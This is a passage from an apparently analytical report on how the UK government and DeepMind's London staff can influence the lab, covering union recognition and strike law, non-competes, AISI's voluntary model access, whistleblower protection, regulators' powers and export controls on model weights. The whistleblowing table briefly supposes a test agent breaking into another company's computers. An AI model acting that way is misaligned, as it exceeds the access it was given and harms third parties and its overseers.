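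1. The union sends the employer a written request naming the group it wants to represent, called the bargaining unit. The employer has ten working days to respond. If it offers talks, the two sides get another 20 working days, or longer by agreement.
2. If that fails, the union can apply to the CAC, provided the employer has at least 21 workers. The employer then has five working days to respond and to list everyone in the proposed unit. Thompsons' *Trade union rights* explains that people who join the company after the CAC receives the application cannot vote and do not count towards the size of the unit. A company therefore can't dilute the union's support by hiring.
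3. The CAC decides whether to accept the application. At least 10% of the unit must belong to the union, which at DeepMind would mean 120 people out of 1,200. Until April 2026 the union also had to show that a majority would probably favour recognition, usually with a petition. The 2025 Act removed that test and lets ministers lower the membership requirement to as little as 2%, or 24 people.
4. The two sides try to agree on who belongs in the unit. If they can't, the CAC decides.
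5. If more than half the unit are union members, the CAC can declare the union recognised without a ballot. Otherwise it normally holds one.
6. After a union win, the two sides agree on how they will bargain. If they fail, the CAC sets a procedure that a court can enforce.

The third step protects staff who want to keep their union membership private. In a case about security guards and receptionists at a London site, the Central Arbitration Committee's *Acceptance Decision* (2026) describes an official comparing the employer's staff list with the union's membership list without showing either side the other's list. That check extended a ten-day stage to about four weeks. At DeepMind, the first ten working days ended on 26 November, and a similar check would push the decision into mid-December.

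The fourth step could take longer. The unions are seeking to represent only some of DeepMind's British staff, and the company may dispute which staff to include. The same CWU branch has had such a dispute over British staff of the Wikimedia Foundation, the American charity behind Wikipedia. Wiki Workers United's *UK bargaining unit scope negotiation goes to arbitration* (2026) explains that the parties could not agree about managers. The CAC set a hearing for 29 October and expected to decide by 20 November. DeepMind's case would also be unusually large. The average bargaining unit in applications to the CAC in 2024/25 had 93 workers, according to Osborne Clarke.

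### Counting the votes

Before April 2026, a union needed a majority of the votes cast in the ballot and the votes of at least 40% of the whole bargaining unit. In a unit of 1,200 workers, that meant at least 480 votes in favour. The Central Arbitration Committee's *New changes due to the Employment Rights Act 2025* (2026) confirms that the 40% requirement has been removed, so the union now needs only a majority of those voting.

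| Turnout in a unit of 1,200 | Votes cast | Votes needed under the old rule | Votes needed now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 360 | 480, so the union could not win | 181 |
| 40% | 480 | 480, every vote cast | 241 |
| 50% | 600 | 480 | 301 |
| 65% | 780 | 480 | 391 |
| 80% | 960 | 481 | 481 |
| 90% | 1,080 | 541 | 541 |

The reform helps unions only when turnout is below 80%, because above that a majority of the votes cast is already more than 40% of the unit. The organisers who spoke to Steinhorn hope that just over half the office will vote. At that turnout they need about 300 votes. Before the reform they would have needed 480, or four in every five votes cast.

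A narrow win on a low turnout would also cause problems. Osborne Clarke questions how effective recognition will be where few workers are union members, and management would know that three quarters of the office had not voted for the union.

High turnout can also go badly for a union. In November 2026 the British staff of Rockstar Games, which makes *Grand Theft Auto*, voted on recognition. Kerr (2026), in *Rockstar workers vote against union recognition deal*, reports that 1,544 people voted, a turnout of 93.2%. About 380 supported recognition, roughly half of what the union needed. The result shows that the mood in an office of well-paid technical staff can be far from that of union activists. It doesn't predict how a vote at King's Cross would go, because Rockstar's staff had different grievances and the ballot overlapped with the launch of the company's biggest game in years.

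If the unions lost at DeepMind, they would have to wait until late 2029 to apply again, which is a long time in this industry. Once the CAC has accepted a union's application, it cannot accept another from that union for substantially the same unit for three years.

### Union access to Google's offices

A third union, Prospect, which represents engineers, scientists and other professionals, gained access to Google's British staff by agreement. On 2 November Google agreed that Prospect could recruit them in person and online. Stan (2026), in *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters*, reports that the agreement covers the King's Cross headquarters. A right for unions to enter workplaces had come into force three days earlier, with fines of up to £500,000 for employers that keep refusing access. Prospect had signed a similar agreement with Meta in September.

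The timing suggests that the law led to the Google agreement, and a company spokesperson told Kelly (2026), for *Prospect union secures access agreement with Google in latest big tech win*, that Google had signed "to comply with the new UK workplace legislation". According to Covington's *UK Employment Rights Act 2025* (2026), the access rules require employers to let union officials use existing rooms and facilities, and bar them from recording union meetings or sending managers to them.

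Access gives Prospect no power to bargain. If the union signs up enough members, it plans to seek recognition and a say in how Google introduces AI at work. It could then be competing with the CWU and Unite, because once an employer recognises one independent union, another's application for the same workers is generally blocked.

The access right is a notable precedent for host governments. Parliament has given union recruiters a legal route into Platform 37, backed by fines, while AISI's staff can test Google's models only if the company cooperates.

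### What Google would have to negotiate

Steinhorn reports that DeepMind's legal argument against the campaign's demands is that staff can bargain only over matters such as holiday pay and hours. This is close to correct for statutory recognition. When the Central Arbitration Committee (CAC) imposes bargaining, the bargaining covers pay, hours and holidays. The employer must also consult the union about staff training.

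Courts have read the list fairly broadly. In 2017 the Court of Appeal held that the airline Jet2 had to negotiate with its pilots' union about rosters, because rosters relate to hours. DeepMind's unions could use that reasoning to raise late-night work before a model launch, but they probably could not show that the Pentagon's use of Gemini relates to hours.

The employer also does not have to agree to anything. If Google refused to follow a bargaining procedure set by the CAC, a court could order it to comply. But Google could still attend every meeting, consider the unions' proposals and reject them all. The unions could therefore win the ballot and still have no legal means of making Google discuss the issue that started the campaign.

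A voluntary agreement could go much further, because the parties can choose the subjects. The agreement that Rockstar's staff rejected would have covered bonuses and pensions and required consultation about layoffs and the introduction of AI, according to Inquisitr's *Rockstar Games' U.K. staff vote 75.3% against union recognition* (2026). Google and the unions could likewise agree to discuss military customers, even after the CAC ordered recognition.

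Whether such promises would be enforceable depends on where they appear. English law presumes that an agreement between a union and an employer is not a binding contract unless it is in writing and states that it is. A promise to set up an ethics body might therefore be only morally binding. A right to refuse projects would be stronger if it became part of each researcher's employment contract. If Google disciplined a researcher for refusing military work, the researcher could then rely on the contract in a British court or tribunal without needing the union to sue.

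Even that right would protect the employee more than it restrained the company. If 30 researchers declined to adapt Gemini for a military customer, Google could give the job to 30 others, perhaps in California. The right would affect Google's decisions only if many researchers used it, or if the few who did were very hard to replace.

### Would a strike over military contracts be lawful?

A researcher who strikes normally breaks their employment contract, and a union that calls the strike is liable for persuading workers to break theirs. *Industrial Action and Trade Union Liability* (McAlpine and Cabrelli, 2020) discusses the immunities Parliament created to protect unions from this liability. The main immunity applies only if the union acts in connection with a "trade dispute". Without that immunity, the employer can usually get a court order stopping the strike before it begins.

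Section 244 of the Trade Union and Labour Relations (Consolidation) Act 1992 defines a trade dispute as one between workers and their own employer that relates "wholly or mainly" to subjects on a list. The list includes terms and conditions such as pay, hours and holidays, as well as dismissals, discipline, and how an employer allocates work. A dispute about events abroad qualifies only if its outcome is likely to affect at least one of these subjects for the workers taking action.

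A strike whose only demand was that Google cancel its Pentagon contract would probably not count as a trade dispute. The closest precedent is from 1977, when broadcasting staff threatened to stop the BBC from transmitting the FA Cup Final to South Africa, in protest against apartheid. The Court of Appeal held that this was not a trade dispute, because the staff objected to where the broadcast went and had no quarrel with the BBC about their own conditions.

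Lord Denning, one of the judges, suggested that the staff could have asked for a contract term saying they would not have to work on broadcasts to South Africa. A dispute about that term might have qualified. DeepMind's organisers are demanding something very similar, an individual right to refuse projects.

Later decisions give each side something to cite. In the early 1980s Lord Cross warned in the House of Lords that a union can't turn an unrelated dispute into a trade dispute by demanding that the employer write the union's cause into employment contracts. Google's lawyers would quote that warning. The unions would cite a 2003 case in which teachers refused to teach a disruptive pupil. The Lords held that it was a trade dispute because it concerned what work the teachers had to do.

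The unions' chances would therefore depend on what DeepMind's London staff do. If Google had assigned people at King's Cross to adapt Gemini for military use, a dispute about refusing those assignments would look like the teachers' case. If the military work happened entirely in the US, the unions' demand would look more like a protest about a customer. Many cases would fall in between, such as a researcher improving a general model without knowing who will use it.

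Google could also argue that the quarrel was not with the strikers' own employer if another Alphabet company signed the Pentagon contract. DeepMind's spokesperson said in May that "Google UK" had received the unions' letter, which suggests that Google UK Limited employs the staff. Old Square Chambers summarises a 1998 case in which a London hospital trust used a related argument to stop a series of strikes. The trust planned to transfer some staff to private companies, and the union wanted guarantees about their conditions afterwards. The Court of Appeal held that a dispute about terms with future employers did not qualify as a trade dispute.

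The unions could avoid most of this legal uncertainty by striking over pay. A pay strike would interrupt the same work, and its legal basis would be clear as long as the pay claim was genuine and the main reason for the dispute. But a pay claim would be awkward for a campaign whose members are among the best-paid employees in Britain and say they are acting on principle.

Recent changes have made it easier to call a lawful strike. According to the government's *Trade union requirements*, a successful strike ballot is now valid for 12 months instead of six, and the union must give ten days' notice instead of 14. Strikers' protection from unfair dismissal, which used to end after 12 weeks, now continues however long the strike lasts.

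In the "research strikes" that the CWU described in May, staff would stay at work but stop contributing to core products such as Gemini. This carries more risk for the people taking part. Employers can generally withhold pay from people who refuse part of their job. If the union has not authorised the action, people dismissed for taking part usually cannot claim unfair dismissal.

### Non-competes and paid notice

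Researchers who dislike a lab's policy can also leave, and managers may worry more about losing them to a rival than about a petition. DeepMind has used its British contracts to reduce that risk. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that some London staff had non-compete clauses, which bar people from working for a competitor for a set period after leaving. Six months was common for people working on Gemini, and some senior researchers had a year. DeepMind kept paying them during that period. Google said it used such clauses selectively.

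A lab can get a similar result with a long notice period. During garden leave, a researcher who has resigned stays at home on full pay. They are still an employee, so they usually can't start work elsewhere until the notice period ends, and by then much of what they know about the next model may be out of date.

British law gives Google more control than California law does over when its staff can join a competitor. In California, non-competes for employees are void with few exceptions, so a Gemini researcher in Mountain View can join OpenAI the following week. A colleague doing the same work in London may have to wait until the next generation of models is out. English courts enforce a non-compete only if it goes no further than is reasonably necessary to protect a legitimate interest, such as trade secrets. Six months seems defensible for someone with detailed knowledge of an unreleased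 model, but a year would be harder to justify for a junior engineer.

For several years, British governments have considered restricting non-compete clauses. The Conservatives proposed a three-month limit in 2023 but did not legislate for it. In November 2025 the Labour government published a working paper with options that included a limit on length, a complete ban, and a ban only for people earning below a certain amount. The consultation closed in February 2026. Courts still apply their reasonableness test.

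A ban on non-compete clauses only for lower earners would not help DeepMind's researchers. A three-month limit would help them, unless DeepMind lengthened their notice periods, which the 2023 proposal would not have restricted. A government that wanted to make researchers' threat to leave more credible would also have to address garden leave.

### Staff leverage and state leverage

Google's staff have changed its military policy before, without a recognised union. In 2018 thousands signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and several resigned. Google let the contract lapse. Current and former employees have told Nolan that staff now have less leverage because layoffs and cost-cutting have made jobs less secure. Hundreds signed the 2026 letter, but the Pentagon agreement went ahead.

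DeepMind's London researchers may have more leverage than most workers. Steinhorn's sources say the researchers are hard to replace and the company worries about losing them. One source, Sofia Liguori, who resigned over military work and published the lifelong non-disparagement clause in DeepMind's contracts, argues that labs "cannot afford strikes" because models need constant attention. These sources want the campaign to succeed, however, and Liguori adds that a strike is not close. Google could also move some of the work to its teams in California. Still, a stoppage by several hundred Gemini researchers would cost Google far more than any likely tribunal award.

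British employment law gives this leverage to staff, and the government can't direct it. Ministers cannot start a recognition claim, call a strike or choose what a union asks for. Ministers may also disagree with the unions, which want to restrict Google's military sales. The Ministry of Defence signed a £400 million cloud contract with Google in 2025. If a government asked DeepMind to do more defence work, the unions might oppose it.

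The state itself can change the rules under which staff and management deal with each other. It has already made union recognition easier and opened workplaces to unions, but those changes cover every large employer, not AI labs in particular. Parliament could also add the safety of AI development to the subjects on which a recognised union can insist on bargaining. Google would then have to negotiate about it but would not have to agree.

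Parliament could also directly create a right to refuse work on grounds of conscience. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 provides that nobody with a conscientious objection has a duty to take part in the activities it governs. A similar clause for AI would give DeepMind's researchers one of their main demands without a ballot or Google's consent.

The difficult part would be defining "take part". In 2014 the Supreme Court limited the equivalent right in abortion law to people with a hands-on role, in a case brought by two Glasgow midwives who objected to supervising staff involved in abortions. Under that approach, an engineer adapting Gemini to select military targets could refuse, but someone who had helped train the general model a year earlier probably could not.

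## How can a government find out what happens inside a lab on its soil?

British officials can ask a lab what it is doing, hear from staff who come forward, or use legal powers to demand answers. For frontier models, they rely mostly on asking, because no British statute requires a lab to show officials an unreleased model.

### What the labs have promised AISI

In 2025 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which then oversaw AISI, signed a memorandum of understanding with each of the three leading labs. The promises to AISI became more specific during the year.

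DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), signed in February, says the two sides "will continue their research collaboration" on what AI systems can do and the security risks they pose. It doesn't promise access to any model. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025), published in July, says cooperation "may include" a new programme for sharing technical information with AISI. OpenAI (2025) described its undertakings as "non-binding commitments to explore".

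Google went furthest, offering AISI "priority technical access to its frontier models" for three years under DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (December 2025). But the memorandum does not define "priority" or require access before release.

Each memorandum is expressly voluntary and not legally binding. If Google refused to show AISI its next model, ministers could complain but would have no grounds to sue. Although Hassabis signed Google's agreement, it is with Google LLC of Mountain View, California, not DeepMind Technologies in London, so even a binding version would have been a contract with a US company.

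Google DeepMind and AISI signed a separate research agreement at the same time. In *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute*, Isaac and Larter (2025) wrote for DeepMind that the agreement includes sharing proprietary models and data for work on subjects such as monitoring a model's written reasoning. In *Google DeepMind agrees to sweeping partnership with U.K. government*, Kahn (2025) asked whether AISI could stay objective about a partner's models. Isaac did not answer directly, but called the research "a separate kind of relationship" and said that no money would change hands. Even without the agreement, AISI would have a reason to be tactful, since it needs the company's goodwill to see the next model.

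Testing can reveal a lot about a finished model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before release. Testing reveals much less about abandoned training runs, or about an agent that holds the lab's passwords and works inside its network. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* notes that any testing law would have to settle whether evaluators get only the base model or the agent with its tools and permissions.

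### Did DeepMind's London headquarters get AISI earlier access?

The release of Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 suggests that a government cannot rely on a lab's voluntary promises to find out what happens inside it. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, Google had promised to publish its risk assessments and to say whether outside bodies, such as government institutes, had taken part in testing. It released the model without a safety report. According to TIME, a short one followed 22 days later, and a longer version on 28 April mentioned external testers without naming them. When Fortune (2025) asked whether the UK AI Security Institute had tested the model, Google did not answer.

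In August, 60 MPs and peers signed a letter accusing Google DeepMind of "a troubling breach of trust". The campaign group PauseAI, which published the letter, had chosen Google partly because DeepMind was close by. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) quotes a spokesperson as saying that Google's models undergo safety checks by AISI and others, and that "Gemini 2.5 is no exception". This was true, but the spokesperson did not say when AISI received the model. Google told TIME that it had shared the model with AISI only after the release, so AISI could not have found a problem before the public could use it.

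The Seoul pledge gave Britain no special claim to information as the host state. Under the pledge, companies were to give trusted bodies, including their "home governments" (for Google, the US government), details that were too sensitive to publish.

Access later improved at DeepMind and at other labs. In a question recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an MP referred to AISI's access to Gemini 3 before its release and asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had provided the same. Narayan refused to give a "running commentary", but told Parliament in July 2026 that AISI was getting early access to recent core models from DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI.

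Two months later, Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 without letting AISI test it first. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reports that similar American organisations did get access, and that AISI had never before missed a pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that the decision caused concern in Whitehall. In October, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026), citing the *Telegraph*, reported that the White House had reversed a decision to block British officials from testing advanced US models. That block may have been why Anthropic refused.

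DeepMind and Anthropic have each released at least one important model without involving AISI beforehand, although only DeepMind has its headquarters in London. The companies' own choices, and lately Washington's, seem to affect AISI's access more than the location of their headquarters does, though two cases are a small sample and ministers don't publish the dates on which AISI receives models. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists the lack of statutory powers over model access among the gaps in British law.

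### What a whistleblower can report

Staff know about the abandoned runs and internal agents that AISI rarely sees. The Employment Rights Act 1996 forbids employers from punishing workers for certain reports of wrongdoing, called "protected disclosures". Dismissing someone mainly for making one is automatically unfair, however long they have worked there, and compensation is uncapped.

The worker must disclose information, not just an opinion. They must also reasonably believe that the disclosure is in the public interest and that it tends to show at least one of the following:

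- a crime
- a breach of a legal obligation
- a miscarriage of justice
- a danger to someone's health or safety
- damage to the environment
- sexual harassment, which Parliament added in 2026
- deliberate concealment of any of these.

The worker's belief can be mistaken, provided it was reasonable. The wrongdoing can also be abroad, because section 43B covers failures outside the UK and breaches of foreign law. British law could therefore protect a researcher at Platform 37 who reported that colleagues in Mountain View had broken California's frontier AI law.

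None of the categories refers to AI, so a researcher has to fit the concern into an older category. The table applies the Act to some likely cases.

| What the researcher knows | Closest category | Does it fit? |
|---|---|---|
| The lab trained a model on personal data unlawfully | Legal obligation | Yes |
| The lab broke California's frontier AI law | Legal obligation | Yes, although the law is foreign |
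| A test agent broke into another company's computers | Crime or legal obligation | Probably, though a hacking offence requires a person's intent |
| An unreleased model gives working instructions for a pathogen, and managers plan to release it anyway | Health or safety | Probably |
| The lab missed a voluntary deadline for a safety report | None | No, unless the delay also hid a danger or broke a law |
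| The lab's research could one day produce an AI nobody can control | Health or safety | Uncertain |

The last case is hard because the Act covers a danger that exists already or is "likely". In *Kraus v Penna* (2003), the Employment Appeal Tribunal held that "likely" means more probable than not. A researcher who puts the chance of catastrophe at 5% seems to fail that test. But the Act refers to safety that is likely to be *endangered*, and a 5% chance of death is already a serious danger. A tribunal could accept that argument, especially if the researcher had test results and not only a forecast. *Kraus* did not settle the point because it concerned a possible breach of employment law.

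Whistleblower protection has a bigger gap when a lab breaks a voluntary promise. If a DeepMind employee had revealed in March 2025 that AISI had not yet received Gemini 2.5 Pro, the employee would have exposed at most a broken pledge. Because the pledge was not a legal obligation, the disclosure would have needed some other basis for protection, such as evidence that the model was dangerous.

### Whom to tell

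A worker can always report to the employer, or to a lawyer while getting legal advice. The government also keeps a list of "prescribed persons", official bodies that each take reports on particular subjects. Workers can report to these bodies if they reasonably believe the information is substantially true. The Information Commissioner covers data protection, the Competition and Markets Authority covers competition and consumer law, and the Health and Safety Executive covers dangers to the public from people's work. MPs can receive reports on any subject the list covers.

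AISI is not on the list. To be protected, a researcher who emails it about a dangerous model must meet stricter conditions, similar to those for going to a newspaper. They must not act for personal gain, and going outside the usual channels must be reasonable. They must normally also have raised the matter already, or have good reason to fear retaliation or the destruction of evidence. The law relaxes some of these conditions for exceptionally serious wrongdoing. It is safer to tell the HSE or an MP, who can then ask AISI for advice, but an engineer may not know that. Ministers could add AISI to the list by order, without a new Act of Parliament.

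The former DeepMind engineer's tribunal claim against Google may test some of these rules. According to a *Guardian* extract published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, the engineer regards emails and leaflets to colleagues as whistleblowing. Google could answer that colleagues are not "the employer", and that the leaflets contained more opinion than information. The two sides also disagree about whether the engineer was dismissed, since Google concluded that the engineer had resigned.

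### DeepMind's lifelong ban on criticism

In November 2026 DeepMind's British staff protested against a contract clause that forbids them to criticise Google, even after they leave. Sofia Liguori, who resigned in October, had drawn attention to the clause by publicly defying it. Colleagues then checked their own contracts and found similar terms, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026), a summary of reporting by the *Washington Post*. Dozens joined an internal discussion.

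Section 43J of the 1996 Act makes any agreement between a worker and an employer void "in so far as it purports to preclude" a protected disclosure. The words "in so far as" leave the rest of the clause in place. Parliament wrote this rule because employers could otherwise use the contract to remove a worker's right to report wrongdoing.

A contract clause forbidding criticism can't stop a former researcher from telling the HSE that Google is about to release a model that helps people make nerve agents. If the same person writes an article calling Google's Pentagon contract shameful, they have probably disclosed no new information, so section 43J does not help. Google could in theory sue, though it might struggle to prove any loss, and a judge asked to ban the article would have to consider the author's right to free expression. If the person publishes test scores from an unreleased model,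 they could breach their duty to protect trade secrets. That duty continues after the job ends, whether or not the contract forbids criticism, and only a protected disclosure would override it.

Google responded within days. *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) reports that an executive told British staff the company would not enforce the clause against people who criticise it after leaving. Google also removed the restriction on former employees from new contracts but did not amend the old ones. Its spokesperson said that Google had "always encouraged an open dialogue about safety and responsibility" (quoted in The A.V. Club, *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks*).

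Staff reasonably wanted the words removed from existing contracts, because a later executive could change the policy, and a former employee would then have to argue in court that they had relied on it. One employee told the *Post* that, if the clause is unenforceable, its purpose is "to basically intimidate people" (also quoted in Wilkins (2026), *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*). A researcher deciding whether to call a regulator is unlikely to know exactly how far section 43J applies, so for a government that relies on staff to come forward, a partly void clause can be almost as damaging as a valid one.

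The UK Parliament could void confidentiality clauses that cover information about AI safety. The Employment Rights Act 2025 takes a similar approach to agreements that silence workers about harassment and discrimination.

### Summonses and information notices

Committees of MPs can summon people and documents. In 2018 Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, repeatedly declined to appear before a Commons committee investigating disinformation. The committee got some of what it wanted from Ted Kramer, an American software entrepreneur who was suing Facebook. While Kramer was visiting London with internal Facebook documents that a Californian court had sealed, a parliamentary official went to his hotel with an order to produce them. Kramer handed them over, and the committee published many of them.

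By the same reasoning, MPs could summon Hassabis from Platform 37, but could summon Kavukcuoglu only if he visited Britain. A hearing would suit simple questions, such as when AISI received a model. But witnesses can be evasive, and the punishments are largely theoretical. The Commons last fined someone in 1666. When the political adviser Dominic Cummings ignored a summons in 2018, MPs eventually passed a motion admonishing him.

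Regulators have stronger powers, but each can use them only within its own field. The Information Commissioner can demand documents, audit a company and require people to attend interviews, and can fine those who refuse up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. In 2017 the regulator found that the Royal Free hospital trust in London had broken data protection law by giving DeepMind the records of 1.6 million patients. The Commissioner could use the same powers to find out what personal data went into Gemini, but not whether Gemini can help to design a virus.

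Under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, the CMA can require a company to perform a specified demonstration or test, which is close to the power AISI lacks. In October 2025 it brought Google's search business, including the AI answers in search results but not the Gemini assistant, under the Act's special regime. A British regulator can therefore order Google to test whether its search results are fair to competitors, but no regulator can order a test of whether Gemini would help someone attack a power station.

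Health and safety law is the closest thing Britain has to an existing right to inspect a frontier lab for safety, though it might cover only some of what happens there. Section 3 of the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 requires employers to avoid endangering the public through their business, as far as reasonably practicable. Inspectors from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) can enter a workplace without a warrant, examine documents and require people to answer questions. The Act's wording does not exclude software, although Parliament had factories and building sites in mind. An inspector could argue that testing a dangerous agent at Google's King's Cross site is a work activity that puts the public at risk. Google would probably challenge that argument, and the HSE would need help from the AI Security Institute (AISI) to understand what it found.

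All these demands work better against a company with a business in Britain to protect. In October 2025 the communications regulator, Ofcom, fined 4chan, an American message board with no British office, £20,000 for ignoring a request for information. 4chan refused to pay and, with another website, had already sued Ofcom in an American court. Google would put its London business at risk if it treated a British regulator that way.

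### The search of X's Paris office

Police can search a lab only if they suspect a crime. In England, they normally ask a judge or magistrate for a warrant under the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, and confidential business records usually require a judge's order. Officers on the premises can demand electronic information that is accessible from there, even if it is stored elsewhere. This could matter a great deal at Platform 37, where staff use laptops to open files on American servers, although it is unclear whether the law covers data held abroad. Since training a dangerous model is not itself a crime, police would have to suspect something else, such as fraud or hacking.

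France provides the closest recent example. On 3 February 2026, prosecutors and police searched the Paris office of X, the social network that merged with Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, in 2025. Europol, the EU's police agency, supported the search. Prosecutors were investigating whether X had manipulated its recommendation algorithm, which X had refused to let them access. The investigation had grown to include Holocaust denial and sexual deepfakes produced by Grok, xAI's chatbot. They summoned Musk and Linda Yaccarino, X's former chief executive, to voluntary interviews on 20 April, and called other employees as witnesses. X called the search political theatre.

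Musk did not attend. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the US Justice Department had refused to help the investigation, which the department saw as an attempt to regulate an American platform through a prosecution. French officers could enter the office without Washington's permission, but they could not make Musk attend.

A government can more easily put legal pressure on a manager who travels to its territory. In August 2024 French police arrested Pavel Durov, the head of the messaging service Telegram, when he landed near Paris, and a judge barred him from leaving the country. The next month, probably because of the arrest, Telegram announced that it would give authorities the phone numbers and IP addresses of users who broke its rules if it received a valid legal request.

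A search of DeepMind might reveal more than a search of X's Paris office, because many of the people who build Gemini are in London and could explain what investigators found, whereas X's algorithm engineers were mostly elsewhere. But a search is a poor way to monitor research. Officers would have to suspect a crime first, they would see the lab on only one day, and Google could cut off the office's access to its servers once it learned of the search.

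### Secret notices and Apple

The UK's Investigatory Powers Act 2016 lets ministers require a telecommunications operator to maintain the ability to hand over communications when officials have a warrant. The definition of an operator covers Google, which runs Gmail, and probably a company whose chatbot stores users' messages. A judge called a judicial commissioner must approve the order, known as a technical capability notice, before ministers issue it. The company must not reveal that it has received one.

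For a lab, such a notice would mainly expose what users typed into a chatbot, not how the company trained the model. A national security notice is more flexible, because it can require an operator in the UK to take any steps that ministers consider necessary for national security, such as helping an intelligence agency. Ministers might try to use one to get the results of a lab's dangerous-capability tests. It is uncertain whether the Act permits that, and outsiders would not know if it had happened because the notices are secret.

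In January 2025 the Home Office used a technical capability notice to demand that Apple provide access to encrypted iCloud backups. Even Apple can't read backups protected by its strongest encryption, Advanced Data Protection. The order, which reportedly covered customers worldwide, stayed secret for about a month until the *Washington Post* revealed it. Apple stopped offering the feature in Britain rather than build the access, and challenged the order before the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance. In April the tribunal rejected the government's request to keep even the basic details of the case secret.

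American politicians objected strongly because the order could have exposed Americans' data. President Trump compared it to something one would hear about in China. Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, asked lawyers whether it violated an agreement that lets British investigators demand data directly from American companies. This was a serious threat to Britain, which had made more than 20,000 requests under the agreement in its first two years. In August 2025 Gabbard announced that Britain had dropped the demand. Two months later the *Financial Times* reported that the Home Office had issued a new notice, this time limited to British users.

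Britain seems to have narrowed its demand under American pressure but not dropped it. A secret order for Gemini's weights would probably provoke a similar reaction, since Washington could present it as a foreign government taking an American company's most valuable technology. An order for records of safety tests run by staff at King's Cross would be easier to defend, because it would concern work done in Britain and would not require Google to weaken a product that Americans use.

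## Can a host state stop a lab's work or ownership from leaving?

Britain can require a licence before technology leaves the country, and it can review or block a change in the ownership of a company or its inventions. In an extreme case, Parliament could nationalise the company. Governments designed the licensing and review powers mainly to keep technology from hostile states and weapons programmes, but most of what leaves DeepMind's London office goes to California.

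### Export control depends on where people are

Since 2004, British export controls have covered technology sent electronically as well as goods. The UK government's *Exporting military or dual-use technology* explains that anyone in the UK, British or foreign, needs a licence to send controlled technology abroad. "Dual-use" technology has both civil and military uses. The rules apply even if the technology came from the US.

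An export's destination is the recipient's location, regardless of where the server is. Suppose a researcher at Platform 37 saves a file of controlled technology on a Google server in Oregon. If only colleagues in London open it, the researcher needs no licence. If a colleague in Mountain View opens it, the researcher has exported it to the US. Sharing the file on screen in a video call with that colleague is also an export, as is opening it on a laptop during a trip to California. The same rules apply to encrypted files and to transfers between a multinational company's own offices.

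Export controls suit remote work much better than copyright law, which depends on where a machine makes the copy. Export controls could cover what London researchers do on American servers if the technology were on the control list.

Under UK law, the recipient's nationality rarely matters. A Chinese or American citizen at King's Cross can read controlled technology without a licence, unless it is meant for weapons of mass destruction outside the UK. US law treats some such disclosures as exports to the person's own country.

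British export control does not stop researchers from leaving. A researcher who moves to California without any files and explains a training method to colleagues there generally needs no British licence, unless the method is for weapons of mass destruction. If staff in the US upload a file to a British server and colleagues abroad later download it, the UK government does not count that as an export from Britain. So keeping a copy of Gemini's weights at Google's Waltham Cross data centre would not, on its own, let officials stop the company from retrieving them.

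### Are model weights on the control list?

In export control law, "technology" means the specific information needed to develop, produce or use goods or software. Azman (2025), a barrister, argues in *Owning the Code, Losing Control* that model weights fit this definition because they contain the information needed to use or reproduce a model's capabilities, but acknowledges that this is debated.

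Technology that meets the definition generally needs a licence only if it relates to something on the control list and is "required" for that item. The UK government's *UK Strategic Export Control List* (2025) defines "required" technology as the portion "peculiarly responsible" for the item's controlled performance or functions. The weights of a model built solely to guide a listed missile might qualify. Gemini can help with rocket engineering, but it is also used for unrelated tasks such as drafting emails, so its weights are not peculiarly responsible for any missile's performance.

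The entries closest to frontier AI came into force on 16 December 2025. The Export Control Joint Unit's *NTE 2025/30* (2025) lists advanced chips, computers that contain them, quantum computers and the technology for making an advanced type of transistor. None of the entries mentions model weights, training data or training methods. A London engineer who helped design Google's AI chips might handle controlled technology, but a researcher choosing Gemini's training data almost certainly would not.

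An analysis by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) supports this reading. Basic learning algorithms have so many uses that they would rarely meet the "required" test, even if a developer used them to build a controlled model. A dataset that an arms company has labelled for one weapon is much easier to classify. SIPRI warns that controlling every widely applicable model would seriously disrupt AI development and trade.

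Azman's view is broader, because it considers what a model can produce. In one hypothetical example, a research consortium trains a language model on public papers about materials, and the model finds a structure that could withstand the heat of a rocket exhaust. Officials then require a licence before the consortium can share the model abroad. By that reasoning, any sufficiently capable general model would become controlled technology, because it could help design many of the items on the list. That is hard to reconcile with the words "peculiarly responsible". The design for the new material seems a better candidate for control than the model that produced it. Azman accepts that most AI models do not currently need an export licence.

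Ministers could end the uncertainty by adding model weights to the export control list, which the Export Control Act 2002 lets them do by order, without a new Act. Such an entry can be drafted, since the US published one in January 2025 before abandoning it that May. But the 2002 Act ties controls to harms such as threats to national security, so ministers could not use it just to keep research jobs in London. It also protects ordinary scientific communication from restrictions that go further than necessary.

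An entry for training know-how would be harder to write than one for weights, which are files that a company can identify and secure. Know-how is spread across code, experiment logs and conversations, and a DeepMind team with members in London and Mountain View exchanges it all day. DeepMind would have to decide which of those exchanges needed a licence.

### Weapons programmes and the open licence

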